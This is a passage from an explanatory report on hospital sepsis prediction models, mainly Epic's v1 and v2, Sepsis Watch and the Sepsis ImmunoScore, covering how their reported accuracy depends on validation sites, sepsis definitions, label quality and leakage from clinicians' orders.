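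In one X-ray study, researchers trained a neural network to detect hip fractures, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The network had mostly learned which patients get an urgent scan on which machine, and that would be of little use in a hospital with other machines.

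The antibiotic orders among v1's inputs pose the same kind of risk. Prenosis left treatments and staff's own assessments out of the Sepsis ImmunoScore so that it would transfer better to other hospitals. The score uses only age and objective measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory values.

### Two models that moved without retraining

A sepsis model can perform as well in another state, years later, as it did at the hospital where it was developed. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch on patients from 2014 and 2015. The model's AUROC at Duke was 0.88 on patients from that period and 0.94 on later ones. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96 at four emergency departments in northeast Ohio, based on 205,005 visits during 2020 and 2021.

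The conditions favored the model, though. The researchers, many of them from the Duke institute that developed it, used the same kind of sepsis label as at Duke. They studied only emergency patients and only the first 36 hours, which leaves out most cases that begin late in a hospital stay.

The four departments were also less alike than their AUROCs suggest. The 2024 preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the sensitivity at each site when one alert in five is correct:

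| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity at a PPV of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Akron City (attached to a hospital) | 0.92 | 76% |
| Barberton (attached to a hospital) | 0.91 | 71% |
| Wadsworth (freestanding) | 0.93 | 61% |
| Green (freestanding) | 0.96 | 27% |

The department with the best AUROC could catch only about a quarter of its cases at that rate of false alarms, probably because few of its patients had sepsis. The researchers describe "little variation" between sites, which is true of the AUROC, but what staff experience would vary more from site to site.

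Sepsis Watch's advantage over ESM v2 also looks smaller on PPV than on AUROC. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was between 16% and 24%, while v2's was between 13% and 26%. These PPVs are not directly comparable, because Valan and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, whereas v2's alerts counted as correct if sepsis followed at any later point in the stay. Still, the smaller gap is a reason to be wary of ranking models by AUROCs from different hospitals.

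Hospitals don't retrain the Sepsis ImmunoScore on their own patients, because the FDA authorized a single locked version. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues built it with data from 2,366 patients at three hospitals (*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, 2024). Its AUROC was 0.85 in those patients, 0.80 in 393 others from two of the same hospitals, and 0.81 in 698 patients from three new hospitals. Accuracy was slightly lower for new patients, but no lower at the new hospitals than at the original ones. The group of 393 was small, though, so its true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.86. The researchers had planned a single test group that included patients from the original hospitals, but they separated out the new hospitals at the FDA's direction.

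In the 2026 follow-up by Watson and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.82 across seven hospitals, and it was the same for patients enrolled before and after the start of 2022. Three of the seven hospitals had also supplied patients for building the score, but the follow-up used different patients. The AUROC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. The researchers call that range comparatively narrow. It is narrower than the ranges for some simple scores they tested, but wider than v2's range of 0.82 to 0.92. Some of the variation may be due to chance, since three of the hospitals contributed only 128 to 207 patients each.

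All the patients in the ImmunoScore's evaluation were ill enough for a doctor to order a blood culture. Its AUROC therefore excludes easy comparisons, such as between a septic patient and someone with a sprained ankle, so a lower AUROC than v2's does not make it a worse model.

### Local training and training on many sites

Patel and colleagues pooled the published outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. For v1, the average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and I², the share of the variation between them that chance doesn't explain, was 99.7%. The range is more informative than I², because with hundreds of thousands of patients, even trivial differences between hospitals exceed what chance would produce.

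The average warrants some caution because nine of its eleven results came from the network that Lyons and colleagues studied and the other two from the University of Michigan. It also leaves out the Colorado test (0.73) and the trauma center test (0.83), where the model scored higher.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models. The spokesperson said the current sepsis model can be trained locally to deal with differences between sites, and that the four-system test had validated it independently. The first point is correct, and v1's 0.65 is no basis for judging v2. But the four-system test supports local training less strongly than the reply implies. Wong and colleagues found high variability between sites even though all four had trained the model locally. The test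 also had no v2 without local training for comparison, so the improvement over v1 could come from local training, the new algorithm, the change of label, or all three.

In 2023, Moor and colleagues built a neural network with data from 136,478 intensive care admissions in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*. They trained models on different databases and combined their predictions for patients from a database that none of the models had seen. The AUROC was 0.84 on familiar databases and 0.76 on new ones, according to Valan and colleagues' summary. Refitting the models with a small set of patients from the new site closed part of the gap.

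Training a model on records from many hospitals should make it harder for the model to rely on one hospital's habits, because a pattern that holds only there will not improve its predictions elsewhere. The main obstacle is that hospitals are reluctant to share patient records. With federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which a central computer combines. Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning*, trained a neural network this way across intensive care units and found that it performed nearly as well as one trained on the pooled records. The benefit was greatest for predictions made well before onset.

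Local training needs a lot of data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for v2. Emory's six hospitals have that many in about six weeks, but a community hospital with 15,000 encounters a year would need more than two years to collect them. By then, its oldest records might no longer reflect current practice. Local training also takes staff and computing power, as Valan and colleagues point out.

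Local training also makes published tests harder to use. Two hospitals that have refitted v2 are running slightly different models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the other. With a locked model such as the ImmunoScore, every test concerns the same product. A sensible approach would be to train a model on data from many hospitals, refit it locally where there is enough data, and directly compare its performance before and after refitting. The lack of such comparisons is the most obvious gap in the evidence, and a hospital that is training v2 anyway could make one with little extra work.

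### What a hospital has to test itself

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A good result at one hospital therefore shows how the model performed there at that time, and even good results at dozens of hospitals would not guarantee a good result at the next.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, is a clear example of how a model's performance can change over time. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 surgery had become safer and only 2.8% died, but the model predicted 7.6%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over the decade, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem. The performance of sepsis models can change too. Patel and colleagues compare two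 tests of v1 at Michigan that used the same threshold and had almost the same AUROC. PPV was 12% in the first and 8% in the second, and much of the difference is probably due to a lower sepsis rate in the second.

Each hospital needs to test a sepsis model on its own patients, even though it would not repeat a drug trial, because the model's scores can change with how often nurses record a temperature. Tests at other hospitals are still useful. Based on them, a hospital considering v2 can reasonably expect an AUROC of around 0.8 to 0.9, which is much more than hospitals knew when they bought v1. But it needs its own data to set a threshold and to work out the PPV and number of alerts.

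Hospitals usually find out through a silent run, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the results. Patel and colleagues recommend this as the minimum before any hospital turns on the alerts. The patients must be different from those used for local training, or the model will look better than it is. The run must also include enough patients with sepsis. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 stays at the 3.3% sepsis rate in the four-system study. A hospital that wants separate results for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care, as it probably should, needs that many cases in each.

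The hospital can use the silent run to choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than its staff have time to answer. It can also count the septic patients who had no usable score because their blood count came too late, which might persuade it to speed up laboratory results before changing the model. Valan and colleagues suggest having front-line clinicians look at the flagged patients during this period to check whether they are worth reviewing. If the hospital plans to show scores as percentages, it must also check calibration, which tends to worsen sooner than the AUROC when a model is moved to a new site or gets older.

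The hospital should repeat these checks after the alerts go live, but the results will be harder to interpret. An alert counts as false if it leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, and it may count as correct if it leads a doctor to order unnecessary cultures and antibiotics. The hospital can measure the model's accuracy separately from its own response to the alerts only during the silent run. Wong and colleagues could not do a silent run for both versions because their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

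## How much does the result depend on how sepsis is defined?

A hospital that tests a model on its own past patients has to decide which of them had sepsis, and no laboratory test, including a blood culture, can settle that. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, identified sepsis cases from the electronic records of 409 hospitals. At the hospitals with culture results, only 17% of the septic patients had a positive blood culture. The diagnosis also depends on a judgment about cause. If a man with pneumonia has failing kidneys, someone has to decide whether the cause is the infection or years of damage from diabetes.

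Doctors who read the same chart often disagree. In *Retrospective identification of infection in the emergency department*, two physicians judged separately whether patients in a sepsis trial had an infection. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reading 200,000 charts this way is also impractical, so researchers use fixed rules to compute each patient's sepsis label, including the time of onset, or "time zero".

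### Three sets of rules

All three common definitions require signs of infection and of organ damage at about the same time, but they differ in what counts as evidence. The last column gives the times Dutta and colleagues used.

| | Evidence of infection | Evidence of organ damage | Time zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | A culture and antibiotics, close together | A rise of 2 or more points in the SOFA score | The earlier of the culture and the antibiotics |
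| SEP-1 | A suspected infection, plus two SIRS criteria | One abnormal sign, such as lactate above 2.0 or systolic blood pressure below 90 | When the patient has both two SIRS criteria and organ damage |
| ASE | A blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics | A ventilator, drugs to raise blood pressure, lactate of 2.0 or more, or a sharp change in kidney, liver or platelet tests | The earliest of the culture, the antibiotics and the organ damage |

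SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. Researchers and model developers mostly use Sepsis-3. SEP-1 comes from the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, which requires hospitals to report how often they give septic patients a set of treatments on time. ASE comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which wanted a way to count cases that doesn't depend on billing habits. Its four-day rule excludes patients who got antibiotics for two or three days while their doctors waited for culture results. Because nobody knows on the first day how long treatment will last, ASE works only in retrospect.

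Suppose a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | Her pulse is 104 |
| 8:30 | Her lactate is 2.4 |
| 10:00 | A doctor notes possible pneumonia and draws blood cultures |
| 11:00 | She gets her first antibiotic |
| 12:00 | Her temperature reaches 38.6°C |
| 18:00 | Her oxygen level falls, which adds two points to her SOFA score |
| Day 3 | A virus test comes back positive and the doctor stops the antibiotics |

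Under Sepsis-3, she has sepsis from 10:00, the time of the cultures. Under SEP-1 she also has sepsis, but from 12:00, when the fever gives her a second SIRS criterion. Under ASE she never has it, because the antibiotics stopped a day too soon. With one more day of treatment, ASE would put the onset at 8:30, the time of the lactate result. (Viruses can cause sepsis too, so the ASE answer is debatable.)

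Suppose a model alerts at 11:00. Under Sepsis-3, it missed her because the alert came an hour after onset. Under SEP-1, it caught her an hour before onset, and under ASE, the alert was a false alarm.

People applying the same definition can disagree about when sepsis began. For the official SEP-1 measure, hospital staff read the chart to determine this time, called time zero. In *Variability in Determining Sepsis Time Zero and Bundle Compliance Rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018), three reviewers did this independently for each of 80 cases from three hospitals. All three agreed to within a minute in 29 cases, and to within three hours in 54. When sepsis began after admission, they agreed to the minute in 4 of 25 cases. Dutta and colleagues used a version of SEP-1 that a program can compute, which gives consistent answers but differs from the official measure.

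Sepsis-3 doesn't specify the moment of onset. Some researchers use the first suspicion of infection (10:00 for the woman above), some the rise in SOFA (18:00), and some whichever comes first. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three kinds of model on intensive care records from one Boston hospital, using each definition of onset in turn. The best model had an AUROC of 0.87 for the first suspicion and 0.83 for the other two. The weakest model scored 0.84 for the first suspicion, which is higher than the best model scored for either of the others, so anyone comparing those figures would pick the wrong model.

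Much of that difference arose because different patients were excluded under each reading. The researchers left out anyone who became septic within four hours of reaching intensive care, so readings with an earlier time zero excluded more people. When they applied the strictest exclusion to all three readings, the best model's AUROCs ranged only from 0.83 to 0.85.

### One model, three labels

Dutta and colleagues tested one copy of ESM v2 on one set of patients, changing only the definition of sepsis. They did the study at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States with two academic centers, five community hospitals and two small critical access hospitals. They trained the model locally on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, using Sepsis-3 as the label. The model then scored every adult in the hospitals during a silent run from March 17 to August 31, 2024.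 The analysis covers 198,494 encounters and uses the highest score before time zero.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC among patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| NNE | 9 | 15 | 17 |
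| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median time from arrival to time zero | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |

PPV, NNE and lead time are given at the threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity under each definition. The NNE values for SEP-1 and ASE are the inverse of the PPV. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages PPV (called precision in machine learning) over all levels of sensitivity.

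The same scores on the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94, depending on how sepsis was defined. A vendor could truthfully advertise the higher figure while a critic cited the lower one. The difference is about as large as the variation between the four health systems that Wong and colleagues compared using a single definition.

The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 because SEP-1 identifies fewer than half as many cases among the same encounters. At the Sepsis-3 threshold, the model flagged 82% of the patients with sepsis and 19% of the others. If Sepsis-3 cases had been as rare as SEP-1 cases, those rates would have produced a PPV of about 5%, below the 6.8% for SEP-1. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, and v2's AUPRC was about 13 times the prevalence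 under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under ASE.

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 but had its highest AUROC on SEP-1. The study did not test why, but there are plausible explanations. SEP-1 relies heavily on pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, which are also among the model's inputs. Its time zero also comes later, which gives the model more measurements to work with. ASE may be harder to predict because its time zero is early, a median of 1.7 hours after arrival, and because whether a patient counts as a case depends on how long doctors continue the antibiotics, which the first few hours of vital signs can only partly indicate.

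Lead time probably depends on the definition for a similar reason. The alerts gave the most warning under SEP-1, where onset came latest after arrival, and the least under ASE, where it came earliest. A hospital could lengthen its reported lead time by choosing a definition with a later onset, without alerting anyone sooner.

Patients who were never likely to have sepsis also raise the AUROCs considerably. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. Among those admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. The best-balanced threshold for that group caught 69% of cases with a PPV of 19.5%, but it flagged more than a third of patients. Dutta and colleagues also calculated accuracy by location, which the four-system study had not done. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department,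 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The definition of sepsis changes how good the model looks, but the share of its alerts that were correct (PPV) did not exceed 50% under any definition, even at high thresholds that few patients reached.

### How far the labels overlap

*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) compared several definitions using data from 286,759 stays at a St. Louis hospital. Sepsis-3 identified 21,550 cases and ASE identified 12,494, but only 7,763 stays met both definitions, which is 30% of the stays that met either one.

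Both groups were very ill, with in-hospital mortality of 18.8% for Sepsis-3 and 24.1% for ASE. Higher mortality would be expected under ASE because it requires longer treatment and mostly does not count milder organ damage.

In the St. Louis data, ASE onset also came half an hour later than Sepsis-3 onset, whereas in the Mass General Brigham data it came more than two hours earlier. The patients differed, since the St. Louis study covered only nonsurgical inpatients, but the two teams may also have computed time zero differently. Readers therefore need more than the name of the definition to compare one paper's results with another's.

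### Labels against chart review

Chart review is the closest thing to a check on a sepsis label, although reviewers disagree. Rhee and colleagues had physicians review 510 hospital stays for their surveillance study. Similar checks appear in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, which covers ten German hospitals, and in *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*. A review, *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, reports another from Sweden.

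| Label | Where | Share of true cases it identified | Share of its cases that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | Massachusetts and Georgia | 70% | 70% |
| Sepsis-3, computed from records | Sweden | 89% | 88% |
| Billing codes for severe sepsis or septic shock | Massachusetts and Georgia | 32% | 75% |
| Billing codes, several definitions | Germany | 27–38% | 77–86% |
| Billing codes, several definitions | Hong Kong | 5–15% | Not compared here |

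Billing codes miss most sepsis cases, and the share they miss varies by hospital. In Germany, they identified between 11% and 59% of cases at individual hospitals. This supports Singh's objection to the codes Epic used to train v1.

The percentages make the ASE errors look more serious than they were. Most of the patients it missed had low oxygen but did not need a ventilator, and none of them died. Most of its false positives were patients whose doctors had suspected an infection that the reviewers ruled out, or whose only sign of organ damage was a raised lactate.

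Such errors limit how accurate any model can appear. A model that flagged exactly the patients whom the American reviewers would call septic would have a sensitivity of only 70% when tested against ASE labels, because 30% of the labeled patients did not have sepsis and the model would correctly not flag them. Its PPV would also be 70%, because the labels miss 30% of the true cases, and correct alerts on those patients would be counted as false alarms. But 70% is far above the 5.9% that v2 achieved under ASE, so faulty labels can explain only a small part of its false alarms.

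Sepsis-3's rule for identifying infection finds more infected patients than ASE's, but it also counts more patients who have no infection. *Determining the Electronic Signature of Infection in Electronic Health Record Data* checked both rules against chart reviews at six Illinois hospitals. The Sepsis-3 rule found 81% of infected patients and wrongly counted 11% of uninfected patients as infected. The stricter rule, from the group behind ASE, found 52% and wrongly counted 3%.

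The labels can be improved by accounting for other illnesses that can explain organ damage. Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019) adapted ASE in this way in *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping*. Their version produced nearly half as many false cases as SEP-1 and Sepsis-3.

A harder problem is that these definitions leave out patients whose sepsis nobody recognized, the ones an early-warning model could help most. Under Sepsis-3 and ASE, a patient who never gets a culture and antibiotics can't be a case, however ill she is. Boussina and colleagues used an even stricter label for COMPOSER, requiring a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If a model flags an untreated patient who has sepsis, the alert is counted as a false alarm, and training on these labels lowers the scores the model gives to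 patients like her.

Chart review only partly solves this problem. The reviewers in the 2017 study could call an infection "definite" if they found a positive culture or scan, but they counted a "possible" infection only if the medical team had suspected and treated it. Nobody knows how many untreated cases all these methods miss.

### When clinicians would have started treatment

A label can correctly identify patients with sepsis but mark the wrong time. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, asked 153 clinicians at three US medical centers to read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

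This makes a lead time of a few hours less impressive. The median alert at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. If the same gap between treatment and onset applied there, the alert would arrive more than three hours after the surveyed clinicians would have begun treatment. With a four-hour prediction horizon, an alert seven hours before onset also counts as a false alarm, so training penalizes alerts at the time clinicians would want to act.

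The gap on a real ward is probably smaller than seven hours. People answering a survey about sepsis are already thinking about it and have no other patients to see, and all eight patients in the survey had sepsis. Sepsis-3 onset can also depend on when the treating doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the survey respondents and the doctors who treated the patients at the time.

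Weissman and colleagues recommend training models on outcomes that match bedside decisions. One option would be the time at which most clinicians would start antibiotics, but that would teach the model to copy their mistakes as well. The emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's quotes a study of 600 patients given broad-spectrum antibiotics for possible sepsis, a third of whom most likely had no bacterial infection.

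Clinicians also don't agree on a single threshold for treatment. *A Quantitative Study of Decision Thresholds for Initiation of Antibiotics* (2023), which appears to use the same survey, estimated the probability of infection at each hour of the eight cases. Clinicians started antibiotics at 55% for severe illness but waited until 84% for mild illness. Emergency doctors needed the least certainty and infectious disease specialists the most. A hospital that trained a model on treatment decisions would therefore also have to choose whose decisions to use.

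## Does the model warn before clinicians already suspect sepsis?

An alert can come hours before a patient meets the definition of sepsis and still give the doctor no new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis at the University of Michigan. In 85% of them, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or blood cultures before the patient met the definition. A model that uses those orders as inputs can score well by detecting that a clinician is already worried about the patient.

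### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Suppose a model uses medication orders and laboratory tests, and alerts at a score of 6. A woman is recovering from bowel surgery.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Her nurse tells the doctor that she seems confused | 3 |
| 14:10 | The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test and blood cultures | 3 |
| 14:15 | The model recalculates, with the new orders in the record | 5 |
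| 14:40 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 5 |
| 14:45 | The model recalculates and sends an alert | 8 |
| 17:00 | A kidney test shows organ damage, and she now meets the definition of sepsis | |

The doctor suspected sepsis 35 minutes before the alert and had already ordered the treatment when it fired. An analyst who counts every score before 17:00 will still record a correct alert with a lead time of two and a quarter hours.

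A model can come to rely on antibiotic orders without anyone intending it. Training gives weight to whatever predicts the label, and antibiotic orders predict it very well, partly because the Sepsis-3 and ASE definitions both require antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. Ordinary leakage means a model used information from the future, such as a discharge code, and an analyst can find it by checking timestamps. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that a doctor's order passes that check because it was already in the record when the model computed the score.

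Removing treatments from the inputs solves only part of the problem, because doctors also choose tests based on what they suspect. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, distinguish a test's result, which describes the patient's body, from a non-routine order for the test, which reflects a clinician's concern. They cite a finding that patients with a normal white cell count taken at an unusual hour had lower three-year survival, on average, than patients with an abnormal count.

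To find out how much clinicians' actions alone can predict, researchers trained neural networks on first-day billing charges from 42.9 million admissions. The charges listed the tests and drugs each patient got, but no test results or vital signs. The networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records from two hospitals. The researchers did not try to predict sepsis, and the two models had different patients. Still, a model with full records has to clearly outperform one with only the charges before its accuracy is good evidence that it adds to what clinicians know.

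Lactate tests show how strong this signal can be in sepsis. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, report that 99% of the septic emergency patients in their training data had a lactate test, compared with 49% of the others. A rule that flagged everyone with a lactate test, whatever the result, would have a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 51% and an AUROC of 0.75. (The label helps the rule, since the researchers' definition of sepsis counts a raised lactate as organ damage.)

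### Patients nobody has tested

If a model's score rises when doctors order tests, a patient with no test orders can get a lower score. Prasad and colleagues describe a possible "awareness deadlock", in which a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no tests, so the model has no abnormal results to use and gives a low score. The low score reassures the doctor, who then waits longer to test than they would have without the model.

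How likely this is depends partly on how a model handles missing values. Prasad and colleagues quote the developers of one emergency department model, which had a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, as saying that they replaced every missing value with −9,999 because this improved performance. An algorithm can learn that this number means "not tested", and if untested patients in the training data were rarely labelled as having sepsis, it will give untested patients low scores. ESM v2 accepts missing laboratory values without filling them in, as Dutta and colleagues explain, so it too may learn from the absence of a test. Prasad and colleagues cite a review of 107 clinical prediction models, none of which accounted for why a measurement was present or absent.

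The deadlock is a theoretical risk, and the usual accuracy tests are poorly suited to detecting it. Sepsis-3 does not count untreated patients as having sepsis, so a low score for one of them counts as correct.

Patients who are tested late also tend to be treated late. In *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*, a 2020 study, delayed or missing diagnostic procedures together predicted a 2.5-hour delay in giving the first antibiotics. This doesn't prove that earlier tests would have led to earlier antibiotics, because a doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis is slow to order both.

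Unrecognized cases may also be milder on average. *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, includes a study in which 3,794 of 11,508 sepsis cases went unrecognized. Of the patients with unrecognized sepsis, 2.3% died in hospital, compared with 10.4% of those whose sepsis was recognized. Some patients whom a model could identify before clinicians do therefore have less to gain from it than the overall death rate suggests.

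### Version 1 before the first order

Kamran and colleagues tested ESM v1 on 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. They used each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, which they moved progressively earlier for patients with sepsis. The last row of the table includes only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or blood cultures. Sensitivity and PPV are for the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

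| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row is close to the AUROC of 0.63 from the 2021 Michigan study. According to the university's news account, that study excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, but Kamran and colleagues describe the cut-off as the onset of sepsis. If so, clinicians' orders somewhat improved even the 0.63.

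Blood culture orders affected the AUROC more than any other single order. It was 0.53 when only scores from before the first culture order were counted, compared with 0.61 when the cut-off was the first order for fluids. Doctors often order cultures when they already strongly suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

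The AUROC also fell because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. The median number of orders in the record was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the definition. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, so perhaps the other 0.06 of v1's 0.15 fall comes from v1's greater dependence on clinicians' actions.

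The comparison between patients with and without sepsis also became less fair as the cut-off moved earlier. The sensitivity and PPV imply that v1 flagged roughly 15,000 patients without sepsis in every row of the table, so the cut-offs evidently shortened the record only for patients with sepsis. Half of those patients met the sepsis definition within five hours of admission, which left time for about 15 scores. The median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, or about 260 scores, any of which could be the patient's highest. This difference probably explains how the AUROC could fall below 0.5. Record length also makes the 0.87 in the top row too high, because septic patients stayed in hospital three times as long as the others and so had more chances to get a high score.

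So 0.47 understates what v1 could extract from early data, but the model would still serve a hospital that wanted early warnings poorly. It flagged one in five patients with sepsis before the first order, which is about the same share as it flagged among patients without sepsis over their whole stays.

### Version 2 before the first order

Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis for ESM v2 in their four-system study. They moved each septic patient's cut-off from when the patient met Sepsis-3 to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier.

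| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time before Sepsis-3 | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time before the first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC barely changed. Lead time at Oregon fell by two-thirds, but the median alert still came more than three hours before the first order. The drop suggests that doctors there often acted long before patients met the definition of sepsis.

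These lead times cover only the patients whom the model flagged in time, so they don't show what share of all septic patients got a warning before their doctors acted. They also vary widely between patients. A quarter of the lead times at Emory were 36 minutes or less, and at Oregon a quarter were close to zero. v2's alerts were also live, so some may have prompted the order. That may be good for the patient, but it doesn't show that the doctor would otherwise have been slower.

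Version 2 almost certainly is better than v1 at this task. On the same patients, v1 did not maintain a moderate level of accuracy before the first order, while v2 did. But the contrast between 0.47 and 0.80 or more exaggerates the improvement, for three reasons:

- Kamran and colleagues studied only patients admitted to hospital, whereas the v2 figures include emergency visits, which make the ranking easier even before any orders.
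- Most visits to Emory and MetroHealth were short, which gave patients without sepsis few chances to reach a high score.
- The v2 figures leave out patients who met the definition in the first hour without a blood count, and a model has little chance of being first with them.

Dutta and colleagues could test this more cleanly because their alerts were silent and could not influence the doctors. In separate analyses, they excluded v2's scores after the first order for cultures, intravenous antibiotics or lactate. They concluded that accuracy was not significantly lower before clinicians recognized sepsis, but their results support a more limited conclusion.

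Excluding scores recorded after cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but this is a weak test. The study defines Sepsis-3 onset as the time of the culture or the antibiotics, whichever comes first, so the main analysis had already excluded nearly all the later scores. The same applies to ASE, whose onset can't be later than the culture or the antibiotics. SEP-1 is a better test because its onset depends on vital signs and organ damage. Its AUROC fell only slightly, which is modest evidence in v2's favor.

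With a cut-off at the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while the AUPRC (the average PPV) rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The fall resembles the leakage in v1, but removing scores can't explain the rise, because it can't raise a septic patient's highest score. The analysis probably kept mainly patients who had a lactate order. In that group, sepsis is more common and the patients without it are sicker. The AUROC was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, with no lactate cut-off, so much of the fall in AUROC may come from the mix of patients.

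### What each cut-off can show

No record contains the moment when a doctor first worried about a patient, so every study uses some recorded action in its place.

| Scores counted up to | What good accuracy shows | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The sepsis definition | The model can rank patients before the label applies | Treatment has begun |
| The first antibiotic order | It can rank them before the decision to treat | Doctors are testing for sepsis |
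| The first culture order | It can rank them before anyone looks for the infecting organism | A doctor has ordered lactate or a scan |
| The first lactate order | It can rank them before that sign of concern | A doctor has ordered cultures or antibiotics |
| The earliest of these orders | It can rank them before any of the listed actions | Someone is worried but has ordered nothing |

Even the strictest cut-off can fall after suspicion begins. A worried nurse may take a patient's temperature every hour instead of every four, and the extra readings enter the record before any order. A cut-off based on lactate orders can also fall too early, since an order is no sign of suspicion at a hospital that tests routinely. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off in advance and repeating the analysis with other plausible ones. They also warn against using the fall in AUROC to measure how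 much of a model's performance depends on clinicians' suspicion, because the cut-off changes which patients and periods the analyst compares, as both Kamran's and Dutta's results illustrate.

Yang and colleagues propose a more demanding test of whether a model detected a deterioration before the staff did. Reviewers would read a patient's record as it stood at, say, 6 a.m., without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient was already visibly deteriorating. Other reviewers would do the same for later times. An alert after the deterioration became visible but before the first order would mean the model had detected something the team had not yet acted on. An earlier alert would be a prediction. The model would have to run without showing staff its alerts throughout the test.

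The proposal is sensible but expensive, and Yang and colleagues have not tested it on data. It also depends on reviewers agreeing with each other, and they agree only moderately even when they review whole charts.

### Models that don't need test results

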